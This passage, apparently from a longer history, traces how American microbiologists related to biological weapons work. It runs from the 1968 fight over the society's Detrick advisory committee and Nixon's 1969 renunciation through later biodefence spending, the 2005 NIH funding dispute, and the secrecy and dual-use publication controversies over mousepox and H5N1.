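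At the annual meeting in May 1968, the society's executive council accepted the recommendation to dissolve the committee. Luria announced the decision in his presidential address at the opening banquet and praised it as an ethical stand against secret military research. The audience did not applaud. A press release the next day quoted him on the "ethical problems implicit" in a professional society's association with the military. The published address, *The Microbiologist and His Times* (Luria, 1968), discussed the social responsibilities of microbiologists more broadly and raised moral concerns about genetic manipulation.

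Merrill Snyder responded immediately, telling the business meeting that he had been assured the decision had "nothing to do with moral issues" and moving to appoint a new committee. A member named Greenberg said that many of those present owed part of their careers to Detrick, where he had worked himself. They heard Luria's speech as an accusation against themselves and their colleagues, and the meeting voted 172 to 58 to bring the committee back.

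Luria then retreated, telling the society's council that the speech had expressed only his personal opinion, and he and his allies returned to the question of what was good for the society. Robert Hungate of the University of California, Davis, observed that many opponents of dissolving the committee saw this as a judgement on Detrick, which he said was not the society's business. As a compromise, he proposed replacing the committee with an informal list of consultants. Luria instead sent the council a ballot on whether to dissolve the committee or reinstate it, and that summer the council chose to dissolve it. In October the incoming president, Dennis Watson, who had worked on anthrax at Detrick during the war, told Housewright of the decision.

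The proposal was the same throughout, so the change of argument may have decided the outcome. The three votes are not a clean test, because different people took part and Luria had designed the final ballot. An annual meeting voted in 1967, and the council voted by post in 1968. Still, the executive council accepted dissolution before the speech, the meeting rejected it directly afterward, and Snyder and Greenberg said the speech was the reason. Many members were willing to leave Detrick, but not to say that its scientists had done wrong.

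This success was limited, because the society had not asked the government to change anything and, by Moulder's own account, the army had lost nothing it could not replace. A professional body can withdraw from weapons work to protect its reputation without giving any member a reason to refuse it.

### Nixon's decision

The younger opponents were less cautious. At the 1969 annual meeting David Baltimore and Alice Huang, virologists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped organise a protest against biological warfare research in general. They insisted on adding a talk by Matthew Meselson, who was also campaigning for the Geneva Protocol. The organisers estimated that more than 400 people came and that 60 joined their group. The society's leaders, who had spent twenty years trying to keep the subject off the programme, now worried that outsiders had taken it over. They complained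 that panels on germ warfare, including the group of experts chosen for a United Nations report, had hardly any microbiologists.

The government was already reviewing its biological weapons. According to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009), the army had laboratories at Detrick, a test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas. It kept lethal agents to deter or retaliate against a biological attack, and had to replace its stocks every year because they did not last. It also reserved the option of using incapacitating agents first, though the policy was unclear.

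*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects documents from the review that preceded the decision. On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked Henry Kissinger, the National Security Advisor, for a study of chemical and biological warfare, because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. Kissinger ordered it on 28 May. The President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended that the United States renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. On 22 October Lee DuBridge, the President's science adviser, urged Kissinger to finish the review quickly. If the President agreed to end the programme, DuBridge wanted the decision widely publicised to overcome public "skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

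The report of 10 November set out the choices, from keeping lethal weapons to doing only defensive research. Laird favoured research and testing for defence and to guard against technological surprise. State Department officials advised their Secretary to support him. Nixon announced the renunciation on 25 November.

The Defense Department's position made this much easier, since no Secretary of Defense was fighting for the weapons. The senior officers were less willing to give them up. Shortly after the announcement, the government had to decide what to do about toxins. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought only one of the army's toxins deserved further research, but they still wanted to keep the right to have toxin weapons. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson said that the chiefs disliked the precedent of giving up anything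 and would have objected to a ban on fly swatters. The military's low opinion of these weapons seems to have made them easier to renounce, but it did not lead to the proposal.

Meselson became involved in 1963, when he worked for the government's arms control agency and visited Detrick. He asked a colonel why the army made anthrax, and the colonel said that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States, which could afford expensive weapons, had every reason to prevent the invention of cheap ones that any country could copy. This argument from national interest can persuade someone who has no moral objection to germ warfare, and it holds even if the weapons work.

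Meselson was also a friend of Kissinger, who had been his neighbour at Harvard and ate lunch in the same building. After Nixon's election they met by chance at Boston airport. Kissinger asked him what to do about chemical and biological weapons, and Meselson offered to write him some papers. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists his privately circulated September 1969 paper on the Geneva Protocol among the key documents.

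Much of this story comes from Meselson himself, who told it at the age of 94 and may overstate his own role. The government's papers confirm that criticism of the programme worried Laird before the review began and that the science advisers reached the same conclusion as Meselson. Those pressures may have been enough to persuade Nixon without him. Meselson's influence is clearest on toxins, which Nixon renounced in February 1970. His paper on the subject quoted a *Washington Post* editorial asking how the President could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". Kissinger later told him that the section on the President's credibility was the only part that had mattered to Nixon. If Kissinger remembered correctly, Nixon was persuaded by much the same argument that had persuaded the microbiologists.

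Politics also affected the timing and presentation. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved such a thing because he lacked the public's confidence. Scientists' protests were one cause of the American ban, because they had helped make the weapons a political liability. The ASM as an institution contributed little. Its leaders were still discussing whether to hold a symposium on biological warfare when Nixon made the announcement.

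### Praise, then silence

In February 1970 the society's council passed a resolution praising Nixon's decision, with little dispute. Less than two years earlier, the society had been unable to call its own withdrawal ethical without a revolt. Nixon's renunciation had settled national policy on the weapons, so members could welcome it without accusing one another of wrongdoing.

In March the society wrote to Laird about dismissals at Detrick, where many of its members worked. That autumn its Washington staff and Detrick veterans such as J. Roger Porter lobbied the White House and Congress to give the laboratories a civilian purpose. Their letters often began with brief support for Nixon before turning to jobs. Housewright had left for private industry in July and was annoyed that the White House did not ask for his views. In public, these men dropped most of the old defences of biological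 warfare, although some had believed in it for 25 years.

They had not changed their minds. Sanford Elberg of Berkeley, a former chairman of the advisory committee, later compared the society unfavourably with the chemists, who had kept their own committee through the protests, and sarcastically noted the contrast in "professional and ethical maturity". Housewright wrote in the early 1980s that Meselson had made a career of posing as an expert and was "not a microbiologist".

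Only three of the society's presidents after 1970 had any tie to biological weapons research, and one of them, Walter Dowdle, had only held a research fellowship as a graduate student. Retirement alone does not explain such a sharp fall, because a scientist who joined Detrick at 25 in 1943 was only 52 in 1970, a likely age for a president, and the two presidents immediately before the change had both worked at Detrick during the war. The larger and younger membership probably explains part of it. The end of the offensive programme probably explains more, because it removed the large group of colleagues whom presidents had felt obliged to support, and it made a connection with weapons, once an ordinary credential, something not to mention. Alice Huang, who had helped to organise the protest of 1969, became president in 1988.

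The society did not hold an inquiry into its years with Detrick or explain why it had thought the arrangement was proper. It took no official part in debates on biological weapons for about two decades. When it returned to the subject in the 1990s, it treated the weapons as a threat that other people might pose.

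## What happened to the money, jobs and laboratories?

Fort Detrick had nearly 1,500 employees when President Nixon renounced biological weapons. In March 1970 the microbiologists' society wrote to the Secretary of Defense about dismissals, and its members at the site had good reason to worry. Within three years of Nixon's decision, cancer researchers had taken over most of the site, and the army had kept a smaller operation for defence. Military money for biology grew again in the 1980s, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 the government spent far more on biological defence than it had ever spent on biological weapons.

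### Detrick after the renunciation

The biological warfare budget had begun to fall before Nixon renounced biological weapons. *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, a chapter by Franz, Parrott and Takafuji in an army medical textbook, reports that it fell from $38 million in fiscal 1966 to $31 million in fiscal 1969, as the Vietnam War took money from other programmes. By fiscal 1973 it was $11.8 million. About a quarter of the fall came before the renunciation. Nixon's order probably explains most of the rest, since the army no longer had weapons to develop or stocks to renew, and the Biological Weapons Convention was not yet in force. These and later sums are not adjusted for inflation.

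Nixon had decided what work Detrick's laboratories had to stop, but nobody had decided who would run them. According to early rumours, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, would take over the whole site. By mid-1970 it was clear that the NIH and its parent department did not want the expense or the controversy. Detrick lost hundreds of employees during that year of indecision. Riley Housewright, the scientific director, left weapons work for Microbiological Associates, a Bethesda company that sold serums, tissue cultures and diagnostic tests to the government and later won large contracts from the National Cancer Institute.

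In March 1971 Senator Charles Mathias of Maryland proposed to Nixon that Detrick become a cancer research centre. The Cancer History Project's *Proposal to Convert Fort Detrick to a Cancer Research Facility* (2021) records that he attached letters of support from eminent cancer specialists. The National Cancer Institute was then looking for viruses that cause cancer, and took over much of Detrick in 1972. The society's leaders got the civilian purpose they had lobbied for, but by then a large part of the staff had left.

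The people who stayed on military work moved into defence. A medical unit at Detrick had been studying protection against biological agents since 1956, and in 1969 the army renamed it the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID). Its orders were to develop protective measures, diagnostic tests and treatments. Construction of its new laboratory, the centrepiece of the defensive programme, had begun in 1967, two years before the renunciation, while the army was still making weapons. The new programme employed many of the same people as the old one, and the daily work of a scientist who had been working on vaccines may not have changed much.

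The programme's laboratory at the Arkansas weapons factory became a toxicology centre outside the Defense Department. Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, reports in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (1990) that the Department of Agriculture took over research on crop diseases, while work on detectors and protective clothing stayed with the army's chemists at Edgewood. She also found that in 1975 combined research spending on chemical and biological warfare fell to its lowest point since the Second World War. The ban may not explain all of that fall. Nixon had kept chemical weapons, yet the United States made none between 1969 and 1987. Biology would probably have lost some money in these years even without the renunciation, because the Vietnam War had made chemical and biological warfare unpopular.

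The fate of the army's university contracts is harder to trace. Franz and colleagues mention one with Ohio State University for making vaccines, but do not say what happened to it after 1969. Vaccine work remained legal, so Nixon's decision gave the army no reason to cancel such a contract, although its smaller budget may have. Campuses were also turning against military money in general. Greg LeRoy recalled in the magazine Science for the People in 1988 that protests had closed Pentagon-financed laboratories at Columbia, Stanford, Princeton, Michigan and MIT. Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to funding research with some possible military use. Physicists and engineers faced the same pressures as biologists, so if army contracts in biology departments did decline in the early 1970s, that would not by itself show that the ban was the reason.

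### Why defence spending rose in the 1980s

For about a decade after the renunciation, the biological defence programme received at most $25 million a year. Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, decided this was too little. It accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention and argued that genetic engineering, first demonstrated in 1972, had made the old view that germs were poor weapons out of date. Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, told Congress in August 1986 that this view was now "quite unsustainable".

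Estimates of the increase vary. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, wrote that military funding for biological warfare research had risen fivefold between 1981 and 1987 (Wald, in *Are We Gearing up for Biological Warfare?*). Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT, said it had more than quadrupled, and other critics said it had slightly more than tripled. They may have been counting different things, because some biological projects were in the budget for chemical defence. Wright cited much larger sums in *Science for the People*, including a request of $1.44 billion for 1987, but that request covered the chemical weapons programme, which was about to resume production, so it is of little use for estimating spending on biology alone.

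In fiscal 1989 the medical part of the biological defence programme received $66.5 million. In real terms this was about twice what the whole programme had received in 1973, since prices had nearly tripled. The programme had 194 projects under way, worth $134.4 million over their lifetimes. Of that, only $49.6 million was for the army's own laboratories, and $84.8 million was for outside work, including projects at Harvard and the University of Massachusetts. The army was therefore paying academic biologists again, whatever had happened to university contracts after 1969.

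### Where defence shades into offence

Wright objected to the kind of research as much as to its cost. She pointed out that the 1969 memorandum allowed some offensive research for the sake of defence, so research would be judged by the researcher's motive rather than by its results. A government that trusted its own motives could then approve almost any experiment, while a foreign government that saw only the experiment might judge its purpose differently.

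Wright's main example was a laboratory that the army wanted to build at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, to test protective equipment against airborne agents. The army asked for the money in 1984 as a routine transfer between budgets. Wright feared that work there would move gradually from known agents to new ones, and that other countries would respond with their own programmes. The Committee for Responsible Genetics (1985), a campaigning group in which she was active, asked Joshua Lederberg to endorse a statement against the laboratory. A lawsuit halted construction that year until the army reviewed the environmental risks.

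The army had asked for the highest level of containment, although Franz and colleagues say it wanted this for possible future needs, not current research. It later settled for a lower level. Defensive research continued, but pressure from critics led Congress to require more reporting on the programme to make sure it obeyed the convention.

David Huxsoll, who commanded USAMRIID, answered that defensive research differs from offensive work because it starts from different hypotheses. This is persuasive for a programme as a whole, since one that produces vaccines and no munitions looks defensive, but less so for single projects. The journalist Charles Piller and the molecular biologist Keith Yamamoto reviewed the army's in-house work from 1979 to 1986 and judged a third of it to be offensive. Richard Novick, who had helped to organise the microbiologists' protest in 1969, thought that an army-funded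 anthrax project at the University of Massachusetts violated the convention. These were outsiders' judgements about purpose, which Huxsoll's scientists could dispute, and the army made the disputes harder to settle by releasing little information. The Center for Public Integrity's *Biological defense program was misguided, poorly managed* (2001) describes public affairs officials who refused to give out even basic information.

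The case for American defences was stronger than the critics allowed, because the Soviet Union did have a huge secret weapons programme. King doubted the government's claim that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk had come from a weapons laboratory. In the 1990s a team that included Matthew Meselson, who had also been sceptical, established that it had.

Even so, the money did not buy much defence. When the United States went to war with Iraq in 1991, it had no adequate stockpile of vaccines against the agents it feared. Army scientists had been using a defence budget to study exotic viruses and toxins, some of which no enemy was known to have. Congress then let the programme spend no more than 20 per cent of its funds on research into agents that American intelligence did not regard as a threat. The army's chapter describes the same programme more favourably, listing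 vaccines for several natural diseases and help with outbreaks such as Legionnaires' disease in Philadelphia in 1976. Both accounts can be true, because the programme could have produced useful medicine while neglecting the threat that justified its budget.

### The pledges of the 1980s

King explained in Science for the People how military money reached biologists who had not sought it. A committee at MIT had designed an undergraduate programme in biotechnology, and the administration told it to find outside funds. When the committee found none, the administration suggested the Office of Naval Research. The biology faculty debated this for several hours and voted against it. At a second meeting, called to include colleagues who had missed the first, the chairman said that the administration would disapprove of a refusal and that the department's budget would suffer. The faculty then voted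 to apply.

King opposed the application, and his account of the meetings appears without anyone else's. His explanation of what came next is plausible, though. He wrote that hardly any biologist would agree to work on germ weapons, but that students trained on navy money might later apply for more, build laboratories around it and come to depend on it. He worried that ten years later they might feel unable to refuse weapons work, though he did not claim that the navy's programme at MIT was itself weapons research.

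In November 1987 the Committee for Responsible Genetics and an allied group began circulating the Pledge Against the Military Use of Biological Research. Signatories promised not to "knowingly" do research, or teach, in ways that helped anyone develop chemical or biological weapons. More than 200 scientists had signed by early 1988, and more than 800 by October 1989, according to Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate at Johns Hopkins who was recruiting sponsors. The organisers planned to present the signatures to the convention's review conference in 1991, with a call for stronger verification.

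The pledge's text did not mention money, although supporters described it as a refusal of military funds. A biologist who believed that an army vaccine contract was purely defensive could sign the pledge and keep the contract. This was easier still because the pledge covered only what researchers did "knowingly", and King argued that they might not see their military sponsors' purposes. Physicists and engineers had recently made a stricter promise. About 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students pledged not to accept funds from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. Scientists and their colleagues could easily tell whether money came from that programme.

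The vaguer wording of the biologists' pledge probably made it easier to attract signatures from people who disagreed about defence. It also meant that the army could lose very little from the pledge, and the 194 projects of 1989 suggest that the army had no trouble finding laboratories. The pledge did bring scientists' attention back to the convention, at a time when the microbiologists' society was taking no official part in the debate.

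### The anthrax letters

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and members of Congress. Five people died and another 17 fell ill. Investigators traced the spores to a flask at USAMRIID, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked there, had sent the letters. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence, and some people still dispute his guilt. If the FBI was right, a scientist in the American biological defence programme carried out the attack that led to the largest increase in the country's biological defence spending.

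Seven federal departments and agencies increased their spending on civilian biodefence from $414 million in fiscal 2001 to about $7.6 billion in fiscal 2005. *Avoiding the Plague*, from CSBA, a Washington research institute that studies defence budgets, estimates spending against biological attack at about $8 billion in fiscal 2007, some 330 per cent more than before September 2001 after inflation. This is much less than the eighteenfold rise in the first pair of figures, most likely because the institute counted more pre-attack programmes as biodefence. For fiscal 2009 the administration proposed $6.8 billion in regular funding, 5 per cent more than the year before, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. These totals stop at fiscal 2009, so they don't show how the COVID-19 pandemic changed spending on biological threats.

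Most of the new research money for universities came through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. NIAID also paid for buildings, including large high-containment laboratories in Boston and in Galveston, Texas, and more than a dozen smaller ones. Microbiologists could now get more money than ever before to study anthrax, but under closer supervision and much stricter rules on handling dangerous microbes.

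### The open letter of 2005

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thought this money was harming his field. In March 2005, *Science* published his open letter to Elias Zerhouni, the director of the NIH, with 758 signatures. Six signatories worked at the University of California, San Francisco, and were concerned that research on a handful of weapons agents was taking money from research on tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia (UCSF, 2005).

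The signatories compared the grants that NIAID awarded in fiscal 1996 to 2000 with those from fiscal 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned the main weapons agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants for model microbes, the harmless or well-understood species that biologists use to study how cells work, fell by 41 per cent, from 490 to 289. Grants for disease-causing microbes outside biodefence fell by 27 per cent, from 627 to 457.

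The institute replied on 17 March. In NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), officials said that the biodefence money was an addition. The administration had already decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on such research, and would have given it to the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security if not to the NIH. They published the institute's own totals:

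| Fiscal year | Biodefence budget ($ million) | Other budget ($ million) | Biodefence project grants | Other project grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 (grants estimated) | 1,658 | 2,646 | 887 | 3,280 |

The institute's spending outside biodefence had grown by half in five years, about as fast as the rest of the NIH. Officials blamed the small drop in non-biodefence grants after 2003 on the rising cost of existing grants at a time when the budget was nearly flat. They also said that applicants had similar chances of funding in both areas. In 2004 the institute funded 25.9 per cent of biodefence applications and 23.5 per cent of the others.

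They had three complaints about the signatories' method. The second period was eight months shorter than the first, which made the later numbers look smaller. The signatories had identified grants on weapons agents by searching grant summaries for words such as "plague", which also appear in summaries of grants on other subjects. They had also counted grants from only four of the panels that review applications, although 21 panels, and later 30, handled bacterial physiology for the institute.

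The first complaint is correct, but the average number of grants awarded per year was still about 32 per cent lower in the second period than in the first for model microbes, and about 16 per cent lower for other disease-causing microbes. The complaint about panels is more serious, because if researchers were sending their applications to new panels, the four old ones would show a decline that had not happened in the field as a whole.

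But the institute's totals do not refute the letter either, because its "other" research includes AIDS, immunology and allergy, which could all grow while work on model bacteria shrank. The table also partly supports the signatories. Between 2000 and 2005 the number of project grants rose by 917, and 805 of the additional grants were for biodefence. Young microbiologists could see that most of the new openings were in biodefence, even if nobody had cancelled an existing grant.

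The Scientist's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that 77 of the agency's own researchers had also written to Zerhouni, with complaints they did not blame on biodefence. Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers of both letters. The evidence suggests the institute was right that money had not left other research, at least in total. The signatories who blamed biodefence had a better case about where funding grew, although their count could not show how much basic bacteriology had suffered.

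### What the ban did to the money

The clearest financial effect of the American renunciation was a cut of about 60 per cent in the army's biological budget between fiscal 1969 and 1973, with the loss of hundreds of jobs, though the cut was partly due to the Vietnam War. In 1926 supporters of the Chemical Warfare Service had predicted that Congress would not pay to prepare for a kind of war the country had renounced. For biology that was roughly true for ten years. Then fear of other people's weapons brought the money back, and a ban that allows defence does not limit spending on it. In 2005 NIAID's budget alone was 44 times that of the army's whole biological programme in fiscal 1966, or about seven times as large after inflation.

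Some of that growth came from reclassifying existing research. The institute acknowledged that it had paid for research on anthrax and plague out of general microbiology funds until 2003, and then moved such work to the biodefence budget. That budget also covered influenza, SARS, drug-resistant tuberculosis and food poisoning, and the institute's spending on *Salmonella* rose by 270 per cent between 2000 and 2004, largely because of biodefence. Three of the fields that the signatories wanted to protect were therefore receiving some of the money they complained about. Detrick had moved in the opposite direction in 1972, when buildings designed for weapons research became cancer laboratories.

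The renunciation and the convention did not cause the later increases, but they did affect who could receive the money. A weapons programme needs secrecy, and the army had run the old one mainly through its own laboratories. Work on vaccines and diagnostic tests is medical research, which a civilian agency can fund through open competition, so the money reached hundreds of university laboratories that would never have worked for the old Detrick. Many of their scientists had no moral objection to the work. The signatories of 2005 objected to the neglect of tuberculosis in favour of anthrax, and no weapons treaty covers that choice.

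## Did the bans keep research open?

Biodefence money could reach university laboratories after 2001 partly because vaccine research does not have to be secret. Around 1970, Joshua Lederberg and Matthew Meselson had hoped that ending germ weapons would also end secret research on disease. In the United States it mostly did, although some defensive work stayed secret. But most microbiologists had never worked in secret, so the ban changed little for them. The disputes since 2001 over what biologists may study and publish have come mainly from fear of terrorists and accidents.

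### What Lederberg and Meselson asked for

Biologists could see from nuclear physics what might happen to a science with military uses. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment someone produced it, even if the government had played no part. Lederberg argued for a ban on germ weapons, but not on the grounds that it would spare biology the same secrecy.

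In *Biological Warfare and the Extinction of Man*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Lederberg (1969) was writing about guilt when he compared biologists with the physicists who foresaw the atomic bomb. He said that the use of such research in weapons turned his pride in his own discoveries "into ashes". He objected to secrecy because he thought it did not work. He argued that no security system could keep an important discovery from other countries for more than five to ten years, and like Meselson he feared that small states would copy such cheap weapons. He would have been "much less alarmed" if the great powers could really have kept their secrets.

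Secrecy also kept the work from people who could have made it safer. Civilian doctors did not know which organisms might escape from a weapons laboratory, and outside scientists could not check how well it contained them. Lederberg thought security mainly protected "an establishment from both destructive and constructive criticism at home". He asked for public legal commitments against secret weapons research, and for laws to protect scientists who shared data on disease organisms with international laboratories.

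Lederberg had prepared this testimony just before President Nixon renounced biological weapons. In a postscript of April 1970 in *Technology and Peace* (Lederberg, 1971), he welcomed the decision but doubted that it would reassure other countries. He argued that the Soviet Union could also promise to confine its research to defence and then change nothing, since "no nation labels its military establishment as a Department of Offense". Secrecy for government research on disease therefore "must (and ought to) be eliminated". He saw openness more as a condition for the ban to work than as a reward for it.

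In August 1970 he developed this point for diplomats at the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, telling them he wondered whether people would see his career as "a blessing or a curse". The version he published the next year, *Biological Warfare*, proposed more international health research, partly so that countries could watch one another. He thought a government might hide what a secret laboratory was doing, but its own health researchers would soon notice that the laboratory existed. The secret Soviet programme proved him wrong, since Western experts were still arguing about the evidence for it in the 1980s.

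Meselson expected the renunciation itself to end most secrecy. In May 1970 he reported in Scientific American's *Chemical and Biological Weapons* that White House officials had said secret work would no longer be needed. Nixon's announcement had not settled this. In a paper that was in Meselson's files that spring, *Should the United States Conduct Defensive Biological Research in Secret?*, the President's science advisers asked whether any work would continue under military secrecy and whether it would include developing new strains.

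In a later interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Meselson said that secrecy in American biological programmes was "likely to be counterproductive", except for studies of particular weaknesses, such as how somebody could poison a certain city's water. He cited Nixon's promise of February 1970 to keep to defensive research, "strictly defined".

### Publishing from a secret laboratory

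The people who worried most about nuclear-style secrecy were supporters of the weapons programme. In 1946 Robert Griggs, an official of the National Research Council, feared that any public discussion of germ warfare might lead to security rules for biologists like those the atomic bomb had brought to physics. Ira Baldwin disliked those rules, and wrote in 1949 that microbiologists did not want the same. He and his colleagues therefore backed official silence about the weapons while pressing the army to let Detrick's scientists publish their results.

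Nobody at Detrick could publish during the war, and the restrictions also affected scientists elsewhere. In late 1944 Detrick's plant researchers learned that a group at the Department of Agriculture had independently repeated some of their work and planned to publish it. An advisory committee had the paper held back through a voluntary system of censorship by scientific journals. Researchers in the program did not always share their work with one another either. I. Forest Huddleson of Michigan State developed a vaccine against brucellosis, a disease that people catch from livestock, under a government contract. When the army gave his project to a rival at Detrick, he supplied doses of the vaccine but withheld details of how he made it, which the army still did not know in 1947.

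After the war the army relaxed its rules, and in 1946 and 1947 its scientists published 146 papers and a book. These came to 1,314 pages, compared with 5,132 pages of internal reports. The scientists published nothing on munitions or production, but a good deal on how infections travel through the air, mostly in Theodor Rosebury's book. They published only 46 pages on laboratory safety, compared with 776 internal pages, although Detrick's safety staff published much more in later years.

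The openness did not last. Late in 1947 officials decided that the programme was a political embarrassment and became stricter about clearing papers for publication. Over the next two years Detrick's scientists published fewer than half as many papers as in the previous two. A committee of scientists advising the Pentagon, now chaired by Baldwin, pointed out that the programme needed 500 to 600 technically trained people, who could easily find work in universities and public health laboratories, where they would be free to publish. The military accepted this argument, and from the early 1950s Detrick usually produced between 55 and 80 open papers a year.

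Research on airborne infection stayed mostly secret until December 1960, when the National Academy of Sciences held an open conference that presented a large amount of army research. Scientists who advised the army had asked for this to convince sceptical colleagues that a germ attack was a real danger. Within fifteen years the subject had gone from open to secret and back to open. Officials had changed the rules mainly to avoid embarrassment or win over scientists, and had thought less about what an enemy might learn.

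Between 1946 and 1971 Detrick's scientists published 1,632 papers, most of them while the army was still developing weapons. But most of the staff rarely published. The laboratories employed about 625 research staff in 1964 and produced 60 papers that year. Of the 1,202 people named as authors over the whole period, almost half appeared only once, and 21 scientists together wrote or co-wrote more than half of the papers. The papers also left out the military purpose of the work. A doctor reading about how respiratory anthrax developed in laboratory animals would have found only the author's address to suggest why the army was interested.

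The security rules drove some scientists away. In the early 1950s Lederberg gave up a Detrick contract because it required clearances and security procedures, although the research was not secret. By the late 1960s inspectors were visiting Baldwin's office in Wisconsin twice a year, and his staff had to record everyone who entered the room that held his safe. Baldwin was one of the weapons laboratory's strongest defenders, but he grew tired of the rules. He let his clearance lapse and stopped advising the army in 1969, the year Nixon ended the weapons programme.

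### What changed after 1969

Most of biology was open before the ban. A university bacteriologist without an army contract could publish in 1965 much as in 1975, so neither Nixon's order nor the BWC can explain that freedom. The nuclear laboratories had enough money to take over whole fields of physics, and they had their own secret journals and conferences. Detrick, by contrast, had a budget of a few million dollars and had to compete with civilian employers for staff. No law automatically classified findings about microbes.

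At Detrick, Nixon's decision removed the main reason for secrecy, because the army no longer had weapons to hide. Army officials came to defend openness as a principle. In written answers to a congressional committee in the late 1980s, Meselson praised witnesses from the State Department, the Defense Department and the army's medical institute at Detrick for supporting openness. The programme's critics could still get little information from it, so the officials may have been sincere about the principle but slow to release particular documents.

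The ban may have mattered more for genetic engineering. Scientists first combined genes from different organisms in the early 1970s, just after the United States had ended its biological weapons programme and while the BWC was opening for signature. The timing was lucky, since nobody wrote the treaty chiefly with genetic engineering in mind. If the army had still been looking for new biological weapons, it would have had good reason to recruit the field's leaders and classify some of their work. This is the best argument that the ban protected open science, but nobody can test it.

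There is also some evidence against the idea that the bans kept research open. Detrick had never managed to draw microbiology as a whole into secret work, even when it had a weapons programme to staff. And in 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a general policy of leaving basic research results unrestricted unless the government formally classified them. That policy also covered physics and engineering, which had no comparable ban, so openness in biology did not depend only on the treaty.

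### What states tell one another

The BWC encourages openness but does not require it. Its article on peaceful exchange covers scientific information as well as equipment and materials, and the CWC has a similar article. Neither article obliges a government to publish what its defensive laboratories find.

In 1986 the BWC's parties agreed to exchange yearly reports to make defensive work less suspicious, and they expanded the reports in 1991. Governments use standard forms to describe their highest-security laboratories, defensive programmes, vaccine factories and any unusual outbreaks of disease. For each main defence facility, they are supposed to describe the publication policy and list the papers its scientists published that year. This comes close to what Lederberg had wanted, because the reports should show other countries which facilities publish little.

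Around half of the convention's nearly 190 parties have filed these reports in recent years, and fewer did so before. Nobody checks the reports, and many governments share theirs only with other governments, so a scientist may not be able to use them to learn what a foreign defence laboratory publishes.

A state can also leave projects out of its yearly reports. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had run secret projects to understand what an enemy could do. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, and the Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from equipment sold on the open market. The United States had not reported these projects. Officials argued that the work was defensive and therefore legal, but a foreign government would have had to take their word that it was defensive, as Lederberg had warned in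 1970.

### Mousepox and bird flu

In early 2001 two Australian researchers drew attention with a paper on mousepox, a disease of mice whose virus is related to smallpox. They had altered the virus hoping to make mice infertile and so control pests, but it killed mice instead, including vaccinated ones. After the paper came out, critics asked whether somebody could do the same with smallpox, and whether the researchers or the journal should have withheld the result. The BWC did not limit what the researchers could publish about this pest-control work.

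After the attacks that autumn, the American government became more willing to restrict information. In 2002, after press reports compared Detrick's declassified papers from the 1940s to cookbooks for germ weapons, officials ended public access to some of the papers. Ronald Atlas, the president of the American Society for Microbiology, doubted that anyone could make information secret again after it had been available for years.

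Concern about misuse also spread from equipment and germ samples to research findings. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, trace this change to an influential 2004 American report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The following year the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to advise on dual-use research.

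The board's hardest case came in 2011. Teams at the University of Wisconsin and the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had studied whether H5N1 bird flu could evolve in nature to spread through the air between mammals. The virus kills many of the people it infects but rarely passes between them. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The advice wasn't binding, much like wartime censors' requests to journal editors, but the researchers and journals reluctantly followed it while the argument continued. Flu researchers also paused such experiments for a year.

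Experts whom the World Health Organization consulted in February 2012 favoured publishing in full, because health officials could use the findings to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. In March the board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind. It supported publishing the Wisconsin paper unanimously and the Dutch one by 12 votes to 6, and both came out in full within months.

The Dutch government went beyond advice and told the Rotterdam team that it needed an export licence to send the paper to a foreign journal. It later granted the licence. The requirement came from a European regulation meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to Engel-Glatter and Ienca (2017), in *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research*, no government had used the regulation to control a scientific paper before. In this case,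 rules that support the weapons bans did limit publication, although a law written to keep equipment away from weapons makers is poorly suited to journal articles.

Engel-Glatter interviewed 19 life scientists in Switzerland just after this dispute. Most accepted some regulation but wanted scientific institutions to run it. One suggested an independent body, above the journals, to decide who could see sensitive findings. Another thought it very difficult to forbid work in advance, because nobody knows what an experiment will produce. The mousepox researchers, for example, had set out to make mice infertile.

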